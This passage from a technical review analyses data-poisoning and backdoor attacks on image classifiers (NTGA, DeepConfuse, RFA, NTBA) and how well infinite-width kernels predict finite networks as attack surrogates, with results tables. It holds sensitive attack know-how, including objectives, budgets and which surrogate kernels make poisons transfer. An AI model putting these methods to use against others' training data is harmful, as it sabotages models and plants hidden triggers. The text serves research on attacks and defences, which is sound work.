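|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
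| Fully connected, Erf | 49.57 | 41.31 | 32.59 | 25.20 (4,096) | 28.84 | 20.63 (4,096) | 36.05 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 54.55 | 46.87 | 35.06 | 30.06 (4,096) | 32.77 | 25.95 (4,096) | 40.08 |
| Convolutional | 78.12 | 73.80 | 44.84 | 40.52 (8) | 41.17 | 36.05 (4,096) | 48.46 |
| ResNet18 | 91.92 | 89.54 | 41.10 | 33.29 (8) | 34.74 | 36.53 (64) | 39.72 |
| DenseNet121 | 92.71 | 90.50 | 54.99 | 37.79 (8) | 43.54 | 42.59 (64) | 46.50 |

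ResNet18 and DenseNet121, the two networks least like the surrogates, lost the most test accuracy, almost 59 and 55 percentage points respectively. Both stayed above the 10% that guessing would give, so they still learned something about the real content of the images, but Yuan and Wu reasonably call such networks useless for most practical purposes. The learning curves they published with their code show that DenseNet121 still fit the poisoned training images, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on them but about 37% on the test images.

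RFA barely affected the two deep networks. DeepConfuse was much closer to the kernel attacks in effect, and its poison left ResNet18 only eight points more accurate than the best kernel poison did. That gap is several times the variation between runs, which was between one and two points for both attacks. The gap is 17 points for DenseNet121, but DeepConfuse's results on that network varied by about seven points from run to run.

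### A surrogate with no convolutions

GP-FNN does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, but its poisons still reduced accuracy to 36.53% on ResNet18 and 42.59% on DenseNet121, only three to five points above GP-CNN's best results. On the plain convolutional network, GP-FNN's poisons were more effective than GP-CNN's, reducing accuracy to 36.05% compared with 40.52%, even though GP-CNN shares that network's architecture. Yuan and Wu say each surrogate generally works better against its own kind of network, and this result is an exception.

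They attribute both GP-FNN's success and the visual similarity of the two surrogates' perturbations to the fact that very wide convolutional networks behave much like fully connected ones when they lack global average pooling, a layer that averages each feature over all positions in the image. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) found this for networks that are both very deep and very wide in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*.

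This can only be part of the answer. GP-CNN is not very deep, with five layers, and the two surrogates also differ in their nonlinearity. Their poisons also differ in effect. At $t=4096$, GP-CNN's left ResNet18 at 52.51% and GP-FNN's left it at 39.68%. The bigger difficulty is that ResNet18 uses global average pooling, and Xiao and colleagues found that networks with pooling generalize markedly differently. Their result explains why the two surrogates resemble each other, but not why either is a good stand-in for ResNet18.

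### The effect of training time

The choice of $t$ made more difference than the choice of surrogate. These are the accuracies, in percent, of two CIFAR-10 victims for every $t$ that Yuan and Wu tried:

| Surrogate and victim | t = 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-CNN against ResNet18 | 34.74 | 33.29 | 34.92 | 44.75 | 52.51 | 81.45 |
| GP-FNN against ResNet18 | 39.72 | 37.93 | 36.53 | 39.41 | 39.68 | 89.90 |
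| GP-CNN against fully connected, Erf | 28.84 | 28.81 | 29.00 | 26.51 | 25.20 | 33.50 |
| GP-FNN against fully connected, Erf | 36.05 | 35.01 | 32.57 | 25.95 | 20.63 | 43.61 |

Poisons designed for the end of training barely harmed ResNet18, which lost only two points with GP-FNN. An attacker who used plain kernel regression as the surrogate would conclude that the method doesn't work on modern networks. Yuan and Wu attribute the weak effect to early stopping, but they did not train a finite victim for much longer than usual to see whether the damage eventually appeared. So it may also be that a finite network late in training no longer behaves like the kernel, however long it trains.

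Among finite values, the most damaging $t$ depended on the victim. With either surrogate, $t=4096$ did the most damage to the fully connected networks. For ResNet18 and DenseNet121, the most damaging value was $t=8$ with GP-CNN and $t=64$ with GP-FNN. Yuan and Wu's rule that smaller values work better against convolutional victims holds mainly for GP-CNN. With GP-FNN, ResNet18's accuracy varied by only about three points between $t=1$ and $t=4096$, and $t=4096$ did the most damage to the plain convolutional network.

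The best-$t$ columns in the CIFAR-10 table overstate what a black-box attacker could achieve, because such an attacker cannot try every $t$ on the victim and keep the best. The $t=1$ columns are a fairer guide, since choosing the smallest value requires no test results. With GP-CNN, fixing $t$ at 1 weakens the attack by less than six points for any victim, and the poison still beats DeepConfuse on all five. With GP-FNN, the loss is up to 15 points, mostly against the three simpler networks. An attacker who had settled on GP-CNN with $t=4096$ would have done worse than DeepConfuse against all three convolutional victims.

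Yuan and Wu recommend running the surrogate on its own poisons. An attacker who did this with GP-FNN would probably choose $t=4096$, because the surrogate tracks the finite fully connected network well. That choice would give 39.68% on ResNet18 and 47.36% on DenseNet121, both within five points of the best. Yuan and Wu show no such curves for GP-CNN, which did the most damage to the deep networks and was more sensitive to $t$ than GP-FNN.

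The attacker also has to choose the variances of the initial weights and biases, since the kernel depends on them, but these choices mattered much less. Across four theoretically recommended settings, GP-FNN's poisons left ResNet18 between 35.98% and 40.18%, and the fully connected network between 19.40% and 21.05%.

### Digits and larger photographs

On MNIST, the larger budget allowed far more damage. GP-FNN's poison for $t=512$ reduced the matching fully connected network's accuracy from 96.26% to 1.20%. Guessing would score 10%, so this network had learned to put digits systematically in the wrong classes. The convolutional network held up better. Its lowest average accuracy was 15.64% with GP-CNN and 26.03% with GP-FNN, both at $t=64$. Infinite $t$ again worked poorly with GP-FNN, leaving the convolutional network at 94.15%, but with GP-CNN it reduced that network's accuracy to 30.93%.

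The attack was weaker on the two ImageNet classes, although the budget was more than three times that for CIFAR-10. The best poisons reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 99.80% to 76.40% and DenseNet121's from 98.40% to 72.80%. The plain convolutional network's accuracy fell the most, from 96.00% to 62.40%, with GP-FNN at $t=8$. The raw drops understate the attack because guessing is right half the time with two classes, but ResNet18 still lost a smaller share of its advantage over guessing on ImageNet (about 47%) than on CIFAR-10 (about 72%).

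Small values of $t$ were essential. At $t=1$, both surrogates lowered ResNet18's accuracy to 76.40%, but at $t=4096$ it stayed at about 98%. In their code repository, Yuan and Wu remark that clean and poisoned ImageNet pictures differ visibly only in hue.

The ImageNet results are also the least precise. The subset comes from Feng and colleagues, who used 100 test images, so each image accounts for one percentage point. Some averages varied by seven to ten points between runs. With this small a test set, picking the best of six values of $t$ can easily make a poison look a few points stronger than it is.

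### How strong the earlier attacks were

Chan-Hon-Tong designed RFA for victims that take a network pretrained on other photographs, keep its layers fixed, and train only a linear classifier on its features. The attacker chooses harmful weights for this classifier and perturbs the training images to push the classifier toward them. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the attack changed accuracy by more than 30% with pixel changes of about 1%. Yuan and Wu's victims train all their layers, so the features that the perturbations were designed for change during training. RFA's poor results against ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are therefore little evidence of how it performs under the conditions it was meant for.

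DeepConfuse is a stronger competing attack. It trains an imaginary victim network on images perturbed by a noise generator and records the victim's weights at each step. It then returns to each recorded set of weights and adjusts the generator so that one more training step would make the victim perform worse on clean images. Feng and colleagues repeated this 500 times, each time with a new imaginary victim. DeepConfuse handles the bilevel problem by looking one training step ahead, whereas NTGA uses a formula for the whole of training.

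With budgets almost identical to Yuan and Wu's, Feng and colleagues reported much stronger results than Yuan and Wu obtained with the same method. In both papers, the figures below are for a convolutional victim with the same architecture as the surrogate:

| Dataset | Feng and colleagues: clean, then poisoned | Yuan and Wu's run of DeepConfuse: clean, then poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32, 0.25 | 99.49, 46.21 |
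| CIFAR-10 | 77.28, 28.77 | 78.12, 44.84 |
| Two-class ImageNet | 88.5, 54.2 | 96.00, 93.00 |

Yuan and Wu used the code that Feng and colleagues had released, but replaced its imaginary victim with their own smaller convolutional network. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the original had five convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, while the replacement has two and no pooling. The victims differ as well, so the surrogate may not account for the whole gap. Using the same architecture for every attack is a sensible way to compare a finite surrogate with an infinite one, but it gives up an advantage of the finite surrogate, which can include pooling with little extra computation. The experiments show that NTGA beats DeepConfuse when both use a simple network without pooling, but not which attack is stronger when each uses its best surrogate. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a larger ResNet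 on each kind of CIFAR-10 poison in 2026, DeepConfuse's poison did more damage.

This also affects the summary in Yuan and Wu's conference slides, which describes NTGA as 107.7% more effective than the baselines and 96.5% faster. The first number is the average, across three datasets, of how much more accuracy models lost to NTGA than to the better baseline: 57.4% on MNIST, 45.6% on CIFAR-10 and 220% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure dominates the average, and it comes from the 100-image test on which DeepConfuse did so much worse than in its original paper. The second number compares NTGA's five hours on CIFAR-10 with the five to seven days that DeepConfuse took, while RFA needed about ten minutes.

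### Larger blocks, fewer steps

To measure the effect of dividing the images into blocks, Yuan and Wu varied the block size on CIFAR-10, using GP-FNN with what the matching results show to be $t=4096$. Accuracies are again in percent:

| Block size | Fully connected, Erf | Convolutional | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.20 | 77.75 | 89.78 | 91.14 | 5.8 seconds |
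| 100 | 37.02 | 69.02 | 80.34 | 83.81 | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22.84 | 47.33 | 49.61 | 58.40 | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 20.63 | 36.05 | 39.68 | 47.36 | 34 minutes |

The poison is almost harmless when each block contains one image, even though each pixel may change by just as much as in larger blocks. The damage comes from designing many perturbations together. For the fully connected network, blocks of 1,000 images already produce most of the added damage. The three convolutional networks lost another 10 to 11 points when the block size rose from 1,000 to 4,000 images, so even larger blocks might well have hurt them more.

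The times are probably for a single block, since ten blocks at 34 minutes each would take a little under six hours, close to the five that Yuan and Wu give for the whole dataset. They say NTGA starts to outperform DeepConfuse at a block size of about 1,000, but in their results it did so only against the fully connected victims, and DeepConfuse was still ahead against the three convolutional ones.

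An attacker can take one large step instead of ten small ones, which cuts the time for a block of 4,000 to 3.5 minutes. Yuan and Wu report that this makes little difference to the strength of the attack, and infer that the loss changes smoothly as the pixels change. Their results support this for small $t$ on CIFAR-10, where GP-CNN's poison for $t=8$ left ResNet18 at 32.46% after one step and 33.29% after ten. On MNIST with a large $t$, the one-step attack was much weaker. The poison that took the fully connected network down to 1.20% in ten steps left it at 44.02% in one, and GP-CNN's poison at the same $t$ left the convolutional network at 19.25% in ten steps and 81.13% in one. MNIST's budget is much larger, so a single step moves the pixels far in a direction that is only certain to be right at the start.

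### When some of the data is clean

All of these results assume that the attacker perturbs the entire training set. Feng and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of an organization that releases internal data for academic research but does not want recipients to build a working model from it. The assumption does not hold for a developer who collects images from many websites, because most of the sources will be clean.

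Yuan and Wu poisoned only part of the CIFAR-10 data used to train the fully connected network and DenseNet121. NTGA lowered test accuracy more than the baselines at every proportion they tried, but accuracy did not drop much when some images were left clean, because the networks could learn from those. They conclude that it is very hard to make an attack that is strong, invisible and effective at a low poisoning rate.

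This is a severe limitation for someone who wants to sabotage another party's model. Yuan and Wu point out that it may not trouble an owner who wants to keep their images out of the model, since a developer who gains nothing from the poisoned images has a reason to discard them. But the developer would first have to identify them.

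## How closely infinite-width kernels predict finite networks

An infinite-width kernel is a useful surrogate to the extent that it predicts how a finite victim network will behave. How well it predicts this depends heavily on what one measures. In one experiment, a kernel came within half a percentage point of a network's accuracy on ordinary images but was off by more than 30 points on images that researchers had optimized against that kernel.

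### Accuracy, predictions and responses

A kernel and a network can have the same test accuracy while making different mistakes. A closer match is when they give the same output for each test image. They can also respond the same way to changes in the training data. Poisoning depends on this last kind of agreement, because the attacker uses the kernel as a surrogate to find which changes to the training images will harm the network.

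A surrogate and a victim that agree on clean data may respond differently to poisoning. In the worked example with one cat and one dog, the surrogate's prediction for a new cat fell from 0.506 before the attack to −0.063 after it. A victim could make the same prediction before the attack and still predict 0.5 afterward if the perturbation barely affected its measure of similarity.

An attacker can use a surrogate that mispredicts the victim's accuracy. The poison works if the changes to the training data that hurt the surrogate also hurt the victim, even when the surrogate is a much worse classifier.

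### The comparison in the NTGA supplement

The supplement to the NTGA paper contains one direct test of how a finite network responds to poison. Yuan and Wu trained a fully connected network and plotted its training and test accuracy over 10,000 steps alongside the accuracy that GP-FNN predicts. The actual and predicted curves stay close together for both clean and poisoned images. The best point to stop training also matches between the two models on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

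The comparison on poisoned data matters most, because there the network's accuracy changes as the kernel predicts. But the victim in this test is the most likely to match the kernel, because it has the same layers as the surrogate and minimizes squared error, as the formula assumes. The curves also compare only overall accuracy, so the two models may still misclassify different images.

A second experiment in the supplement covers many more victims, but all of them are kernels. Yuan and Wu poisoned 512 training images with GP-FNN and measured the damage to 1,200 variants of it, with different initial weight variances and depths of up to about 100 layers. The poisons worked well across these variants. Yuan and Wu take this as evidence that GP-FNN represents networks of different types, but the experiment shows only that the poisons still work when the attacker guesses the depth or initialization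 wrong. It doesn't measure how far a real network departs from its own kernel. Yuan and Wu computed no matching kernel for ResNet18 and DenseNet121, the two deep convolutional victims, so the only evidence for those two networks is the damage the poisons did.

### Test accuracy on ordinary images

The most systematic comparison of accuracy comes from Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained three kinds of network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a small constant learning rate, and computed the matching kernel for each. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons. The two convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, and only one of them ended in global average pooling. These are the test accuracies, in percent:

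| Architecture | Finite network | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82 | 58.05 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.68 | 66.64 |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 80.26 | 76.97 |

The kernel beats the two networks without pooling by about ten points and trails the pooled network by about three. For the fully connected network, Lee and colleagues trace the gap mainly to the random initial weights, whose effect the kernel formula averages out. When they averaged the outputs of 64 networks, the gap closed. They also improved the kernel's results somewhat by tuning a regularization term for it.

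This complicates the close match in Yuan and Wu's supplement. Lee and colleagues trained fully connected networks four times as wide as Yuan and Wu's, and a single network still fell ten points short of its kernel. The experiments used different nonlinearities and depths, which may explain the difference. Either way, a kernel can describe the average network well but poorly describe the particular network a developer trains.

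Common training practices widen the gap between networks and their kernels. Lee and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, break the correspondence even in wide networks. For the convolutional network without pooling, adding early stopping to weight decay raised accuracy by another 10 to 15 points, making the network more accurate than its kernel. Yuan and Wu trained ResNet18 with momentum, cross-entropy and a learning rate that started at 0.1, so their training conditions were far from those under which the kernel best predicts a network.

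Lee and colleagues also tested whether wide convolutional networks benefit from using the same filters at every position, by measuring how much accuracy fell when they shifted and cropped the test images. A wide network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with weight decay lost it much more slowly. In the infinite-width limit, sharing filters provably makes no difference to the output without pooling. The GP-CNN surrogate has no pooling, so it cannot represent the benefit of shared filters, which a finite victim can have.

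An attacker would need a lot of computing time to use a surrogate with pooling. Computing the pooled kernel once for all of CIFAR-10 typically took Lee and colleagues about 1,200 GPU hours, and NTGA recomputes its kernel in every round. Dividing the images into blocks would reduce this time. Rounding errors would also be a problem, because in single precision they begin to degrade pooled kernels at around 10,000 images.

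Accuracy at a single dataset size can also mislead, because the model that does better at one size may do worse at another. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. If the error is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ training images, a larger β means that it falls faster. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish synthetic pictures of dogs and horses, and used the same optimizer settings for the network and its kernels. They found a β of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel, and 0.185 for the network's empirical kernel at initialization. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel, and 42 times for the empirical kernel.

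The network's advantage over the kernel therefore grows with the dataset, which makes small experiments weaker evidence about networks trained on more data. The proof that wide networks follow their linearization came with measurements on 128 images of digits. Yuan and Wu's test across 1,200 kernels used 512 images, while their CIFAR-10 victim networks trained on tens of thousands.

Making the network wider did not close the gap at practical widths. Vyas and colleagues tried widths of 16 and 1,024 channels instead of 64, and the exponent stayed near 0.28. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, accuracy first improved with width and then declined towards the kernel's. The decline was clearer in a second task, where they tested widths up to 4,096 channels with 1,000 training images. According to Vyas and colleagues, the network and kernel are equivalent when the width is much larger than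 the number of training images, but in practice the width is usually much smaller. Yuan and Wu's fully connected victim, for example, had 512 neurons per layer and about 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

A kernel that predicts a network's accuracy poorly may still predict which tasks will be hard for the network. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the alignment between a task's labels and the empirical kernel at initialization ranks a range of tasks well by how difficult they are for deep networks. This is encouraging for an attacker, who needs the kernel to rank poisons correctly more than to predict accuracy. But ranking tasks is much coarser than ranking two poisons that differ slightly in a few pixels.

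### How the kernel changes during training

The infinite-width kernel stays fixed, which rules out feature learning. Aitchison (2019) made the corresponding point about infinitely wide Bayesian networks in *Why bigger is not always better*. A finite network's empirical kernel can change, and several groups have measured by how much.

They usually compare two kernel matrices, $K$ and $K'$, by their kernel distance:

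$$S(K,K')=1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K K'^{\top})}{\|K\|_F\,\|K'\|_F}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors, and $\|K\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of the vector for $K$. Suppose a cat image and a dog image have a similarity of 0.5 before training and −0.5 after it, while each image's similarity to itself stays at 1. The kernel distance is then 0.4. If training instead doubled every entry, the distance would be zero.

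If the kernel grows without changing direction, the attacker can compensate by choosing a different $t$, because the growth only speeds up training, as a higher learning rate would. The kernel distance measures changes of direction, which no choice of $t$ can correct.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed very quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and more slowly afterwards. To test whether these changes were useful, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, then linearized it and continued training with the kernel fixed as it was at that epoch.

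After only three or four epochs of normal training, the learned kernel made at most a third as many errors as the initial one. After 30 to 90 epochs of a 200-epoch run, it performed about as well as the fully trained network. In the first few epochs, normal training beat linearized training from the same starting point even at the lowest workable learning rate, so large steps are not the only reason real networks depart from the kernel.

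The first epochs also determine much of how one trained network differs from another. Fort and colleagues made pairs of copies of a partly trained network and continued training each copy on the data in a different order. Copies that separated within the first two or three epochs ended in different low-error regions of weight space and disagreed on more test images than copies that separated later. An attacker who does not control the order of the victim's data therefore cannot predict every answer the victim's network will give, even with a perfect model of the average network.

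In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on ResNet18, an architecture that Yuan and Wu also attacked. They computed the kernel on 500 training images during 100 epochs of training, and it came close to its final form within about 30 epochs. They also tried adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training images at each step to fool the current network. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, half of NTGA's limit on CIFAR-10, the kernel settled just as quickly but into a different final form.

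Loo and colleagues then trained a classifier on unperturbed images, using only this second kernel from the adversarially trained network. The classifier was right on 55.5% of adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 51.8% for the network itself. Its robustness must have come from the kernel, since this second stage of training included no perturbed images. Perturbations of this size can therefore change a network's kernel in ways that affect its behaviour. A poison may not change the kernel as much, because its perturbations stay the same throughout training, whereas adversarial training keeps adapting them to the network.

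A fixed kernel leaves this effect out. Let $\Theta_P$ be the kernel of a finite network that has trained on images with perturbations $P$. The similarity between a test image $x$ and a poisoned training image $x_i+p_i$ then depends on $P$ in two ways:

$$\frac{d}{dP}\,\Theta_P(x,\,x_i+p_i)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \Theta_P}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial P}}_{\text{the image changes}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \Theta_P}{\partial P}}_{\text{the kernel changes}},$$

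where $x'$ stands for the kernel's second input. NTGA computes the first term, using the infinite-width kernel in place of the trained one. The second term is zero in the infinite-width limit, so NTGA cannot plan for it. In a real victim, that term could strengthen a poison or weaken it.

Researchers disagree about whether the kernel stabilizes during training. Vyas and colleagues report settings in which it kept improving at a steady rate through most of training, which they present as contradicting the earlier picture. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measurement. Loo and colleagues measured the distance between kernel matrices, while Vyas and colleagues tested how well the kernel from each moment in training could learn the task. Fort and colleagues had also found that the kernel continued to change slowly after the first epochs. All three groups agree that a trained network's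 kernel differs substantially from its initial kernel.

Using the final kernel would not solve the attacker's problem either. In the experiments by Loo and colleagues, ordinary training on clean images also produced a kernel with some robustness. A classifier trained on that kernel alone correctly classified about 41% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, while the network itself got almost none right. The network had already fitted its training data by about epoch 30, mostly with earlier, less robust kernels. As the equation of motion implies, its predictions add up the effects of every kernel it had during training, so a surrogate built from one kernel leaves out the effects of the others.

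### When width keeps the kernel fixed

Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training depends more on the scale of a model's output than on its width. A model with only two weights illustrates why. Let its output be $\alpha(ab-1)x$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The model must learn to output 1 for the input $x=1$. Its kernel at that input is $\alpha^2(a^2+b^2)$, which equals $2\alpha^2$ before training. Gradient descent keeps the two weights equal and stops when $ab=1+1/\alpha$. The kernel is then $2\alpha^2(1+1/\alpha)$, so it has grown by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$, which is close to 1 when $\alpha$ is large.

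Training therefore increases the kernel by a fraction $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ the kernel doubles, and with $\alpha=100$ it grows by 1%. Both models have two weights and fit the example exactly, but only the one with $\alpha=100$ is lazy.

In a wide network, how far each neuron moves during training depends on how the network scales the sum of the neurons' outputs. Suppose a two-layer network has $m$ neurons and divides their sum by $\sqrt m$, as in the usual kernel limit. To change the output by 1, each neuron need only change by about $1/\sqrt m$, because $m$ contributions of $1/m$ add up to 1. Each neuron therefore moves less as $m$ grows. If the network divides the sum by $m$ instead, each neuron has to change by about 1, however many there are. The neurons then keep moving in the infinite-width limit, and the network can learn features.

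Whether an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a kernel depends on its parametrization, the rule for scaling weights, outputs and learning rates with width. Vyas and colleagues cite Yang and Hu (2021), among others, for the finding that infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernels under the standard and NTK parametrizations but can learn features if their initial weights are sufficiently small. Vyas and colleagues deliberately used the NTK parametrization, so the feature learning in their experiments came from finite width.

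The match also depends on the learning rate. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that the test error of wide networks approached that of the NTK when the learning rate was small enough, while larger rates led to feature learning. If a developer picks the best rate for each width, the network may not approach the NTK even as its width goes to infinity. Changes within the normal range have a milder effect. When Vyas and colleagues cut their learning rate to a tenth, the network's exponent fell from 0.307 to 0.262, still well above the kernel's 0.213.

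An attacker who knows only that the victim network is large cannot tell whether the fixed kernel describes it, because that also depends on the initialization and the learning rate, which the victim's developer chooses.

### Images optimized against a kernel

Apart from Yuan and Wu's curves on poisoned data, the accuracy comparisons above between infinite-width kernels and networks use images not altered to exploit the kernel. An attacker optimizes images to exploit the surrogate, and these images may also exploit errors in how the surrogate predicts the victim's behavior.

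At test time, the kernel holds up well in lazy networks. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the prediction formula to compute adversarial examples. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the altered image is

$$\tilde x=x-y\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \bar f(x;t)\big).$$

The attack changes each pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the prediction away from the correct label. The attacker needs the training data and the architecture, but not the trained weights.

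Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. Throughout training, the kernel's gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the network's. Images computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as images computed from the network's own weights, eventually to zero. This is stronger evidence than equal accuracy would be, because the two models' outputs also responded similarly to changes in each pixel.

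This experiment, however, changed pixels in the test image, which affects that image's similarity to the training images but not the training process. A poisoner changes the training images, which also affects their similarities to one another and, in a finite network, the kernel itself. Tsilivis and Kempe say their transfer result needs a broader study across architectures. When they trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, its kernel changed direction early in training and kept growing later.

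In *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024) used a privacy attack to reconstruct training images from the difference between a network's initial and final weights. They proved that, for images scaled to the same length, the attack recovers the whole training set at infinite width. On finite networks with 256 to 4,096 neurons per layer, reconstruction errors increased with the distance between the initial and final kernels, which grows as a network leaves the lazy regime. That distance was smaller for wider networks and smaller training sets. Freezing the kernel by linearizing the network improved the reconstructions.

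The closest relative of NTGA is dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images that teach a model nearly as much. Nguyen and colleagues developed a kernel version in 2021 called kernel-inducing points, or KIP. It looks for a small set of images $X_S$, with labels $y_S$, that minimizes

$$L_{\text{KIP}}=\tfrac12\,\big\|\,y_T-K_{TS}K_{SS}^{-1}y_S\,\big\|^2,$$

where $y_T$ are the labels of the original training images, $K_{TS}$ holds their similarities to the synthetic images, and $K_{SS}$ holds the similarities among the synthetic images. The expression inside is the error of a fully trained infinite-width network. NTGA with infinite $t$ and squared error raises the same kind of error that KIP lowers.

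In the 2024 paper, Loo and colleagues distilled 500 images into 20 and trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons on those 20. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST and animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracies in percent. A linearized network is finite but keeps its initial kernel.

| Training images | MNIST: network | MNIST: linearized | MNIST: infinite width | CIFAR-10: network | CIFAR-10: linearized | CIFAR-10: infinite width |
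|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 originals | 92.85 | 92.91 | 93.18 | 75.06 | 74.60 | 75.42 |
| 20 from KIP | 57.42 | 55.62 | 91.53 | 35.26 | 32.37 | 70.98 |
| 20 from RKIP | 89.61 | 89.99 | 91.44 | 72.23 | 72.76 | 74.66 |
| 20 random originals | 73.52 | 73.54 | 74.12 | 70.36 | 70.18 | 70.77 |

The network and the infinite-width kernel agree within 0.4 points on the original images, but on the KIP images they differ by 34 points for MNIST and 36 for CIFAR-10. The network would have done much better if trained on 20 random photographs instead of the 20 synthetic KIP images, and on CIFAR-10 it scored below 50%.

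This failure probably comes from the small difference between the kernel of a finite network at initialization and its infinite-width limit. KIP does not limit how far a pixel may change, so the optimizer can choose images that give the best results under the infinite-width kernel, even if the finite kernel differs on those images. Feature learning cannot explain the failure, because the linearized networks learn no features and did equally badly.

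The inverse of $K_{SS}$ can magnify such differences. The prediction formula multiplies each pattern of labels by $(1-e^{-\eta\lambda t})/\lambda$, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. At infinite $t$ this factor becomes $1/\lambda$, which is very large for patterns with tiny eigenvalues, so a slight error in the kernel can change the prediction completely. At finite $t$ the factor never exceeds $\eta t$. This magnification at infinite $t$, along with early stopping, may partly explain why NTGA's poisons for infinite $t$ did so little damage to ResNet18.

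Unlike KIP, NTGA keeps every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image within 8/255 of the original. This should help it transfer, because the poisoned images remain close to natural ones, on which kernels and networks agree much better.

Results from RKIP, a variant of KIP that Loo and colleagues derived from their reconstruction attack, suggest that staying close to the original data does matter. RKIP uses the same infinite-width kernel as KIP, but its synthetic images worked almost as well on finite networks as on the kernel. It weights the errors differently and penalizes synthetic images about which the original images provide little information. Loo and colleagues suspect that this penalty makes the images transfer, but they leave the question to future work.

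## Kernels taken from trained networks

An attacker can get a kernel that reflects feature learning by taking it from a trained network. Hayase and Oh (2022) did this to plant backdoors in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*. They also designed poisons against two kernels that leave out feature learning and tested all three sets of poisons on the same kind of network, so their results show how much the choice of kernel affects the attack.

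### A backdoor from a few extra images

Hayase and Oh's main experiment uses CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and deer. The trigger is a periodic pattern that looks like faint vertical stripes, and the attacker wants the network to classify any striped truck as a deer. In this experiment, the attack success rate is the share of striped trucks that the network classifies as deer. It is 5.5% even without any poison.

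The usual way to plant such a backdoor is to take random images of trucks, add the stripes, label them "deer" and put them in the training set. With 100 such images, the success rate is 79.1%, and it takes 1,000 to reach 95.0%. Hayase and Oh wanted to know how few images would be enough. Every extra image makes it more likely that somebody checking a random sample will notice the attack. In federated learning, where many devices contribute data, adding images can also mean tampering with more devices.

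The neural tangent backdoor attack (NTBA) shares little with NTGA except the kernel formula. It adds a few mislabeled images to the training set and leaves the existing images unchanged. Ten poisons make up about one in 800 of the training images. The attacker fixes the trigger in advance and optimizes only the poisons, with no perturbation budget. The poisons need not contain the trigger in its original form.

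NTBA also uses a different kernel, the empirical kernel of a finite network that the attacker has trained to convergence on clean data. The attacker therefore needs to know the victim's architecture and, in the main experiments, the victim's whole clean training set.

### The objective

Let $d$ stand for the clean training images and $p$ for the poisons. The attacker also needs images on which to measure the result: clean ones with their correct labels, $t$, and triggered ones with the attacker's label, $a$. Two letters together mean both groups. NTBA looks for the poison images $X_p$ that solve

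$$\min_{X_p}\;\tfrac12\,\big\|K_{ta,dp}\,K_{dp,dp}^{-1}\,y_{dp}-y_{ta}\big\|^2.$$

The product of the two kernel matrices and the labels is the kernel-regression prediction after full training on clean and poisoned images. The attacker wants this prediction to match $y_{ta}$, which requires correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. If the target covered only triggered images, the attack might reduce the network's accuracy and reveal the backdoor.

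The attacker first picks triggered training images one at a time, according to how much each reduces this loss, and then adjusts their pixels by following the gradient. The loss has many local minima, and Hayase and Oh found that the optimization always ended near the images it started from.

### Three kernels and one victim

The victim was a WideResNet-34-5, a residual network with 34 layers and about ten million weights. Hayase and Oh removed or replaced one part of the method at a time and measured the success of ten poisons on the network:

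| How the attacker made the ten poisons | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Kernel of the trained network | 72.1 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 23.1 |
| Kernel at random initialization | 11.3 |
| Kernel of the trained network, starting from random noise | 12.0 |
| Kernel of the trained network, no change to the starting images | 16.2 |
| Random trucks with the ordinary trigger | 21.3 |

Poisons from the infinite-width kernel did hardly better than random striped trucks, and poisons from the untrained network's kernel did worse. Both sets worked well on the kernels they came from, so the optimization had succeeded but the poisons failed to transfer to the network. An attacker who uses the wrong kernel can therefore optimize poisons for hours without any benefit.

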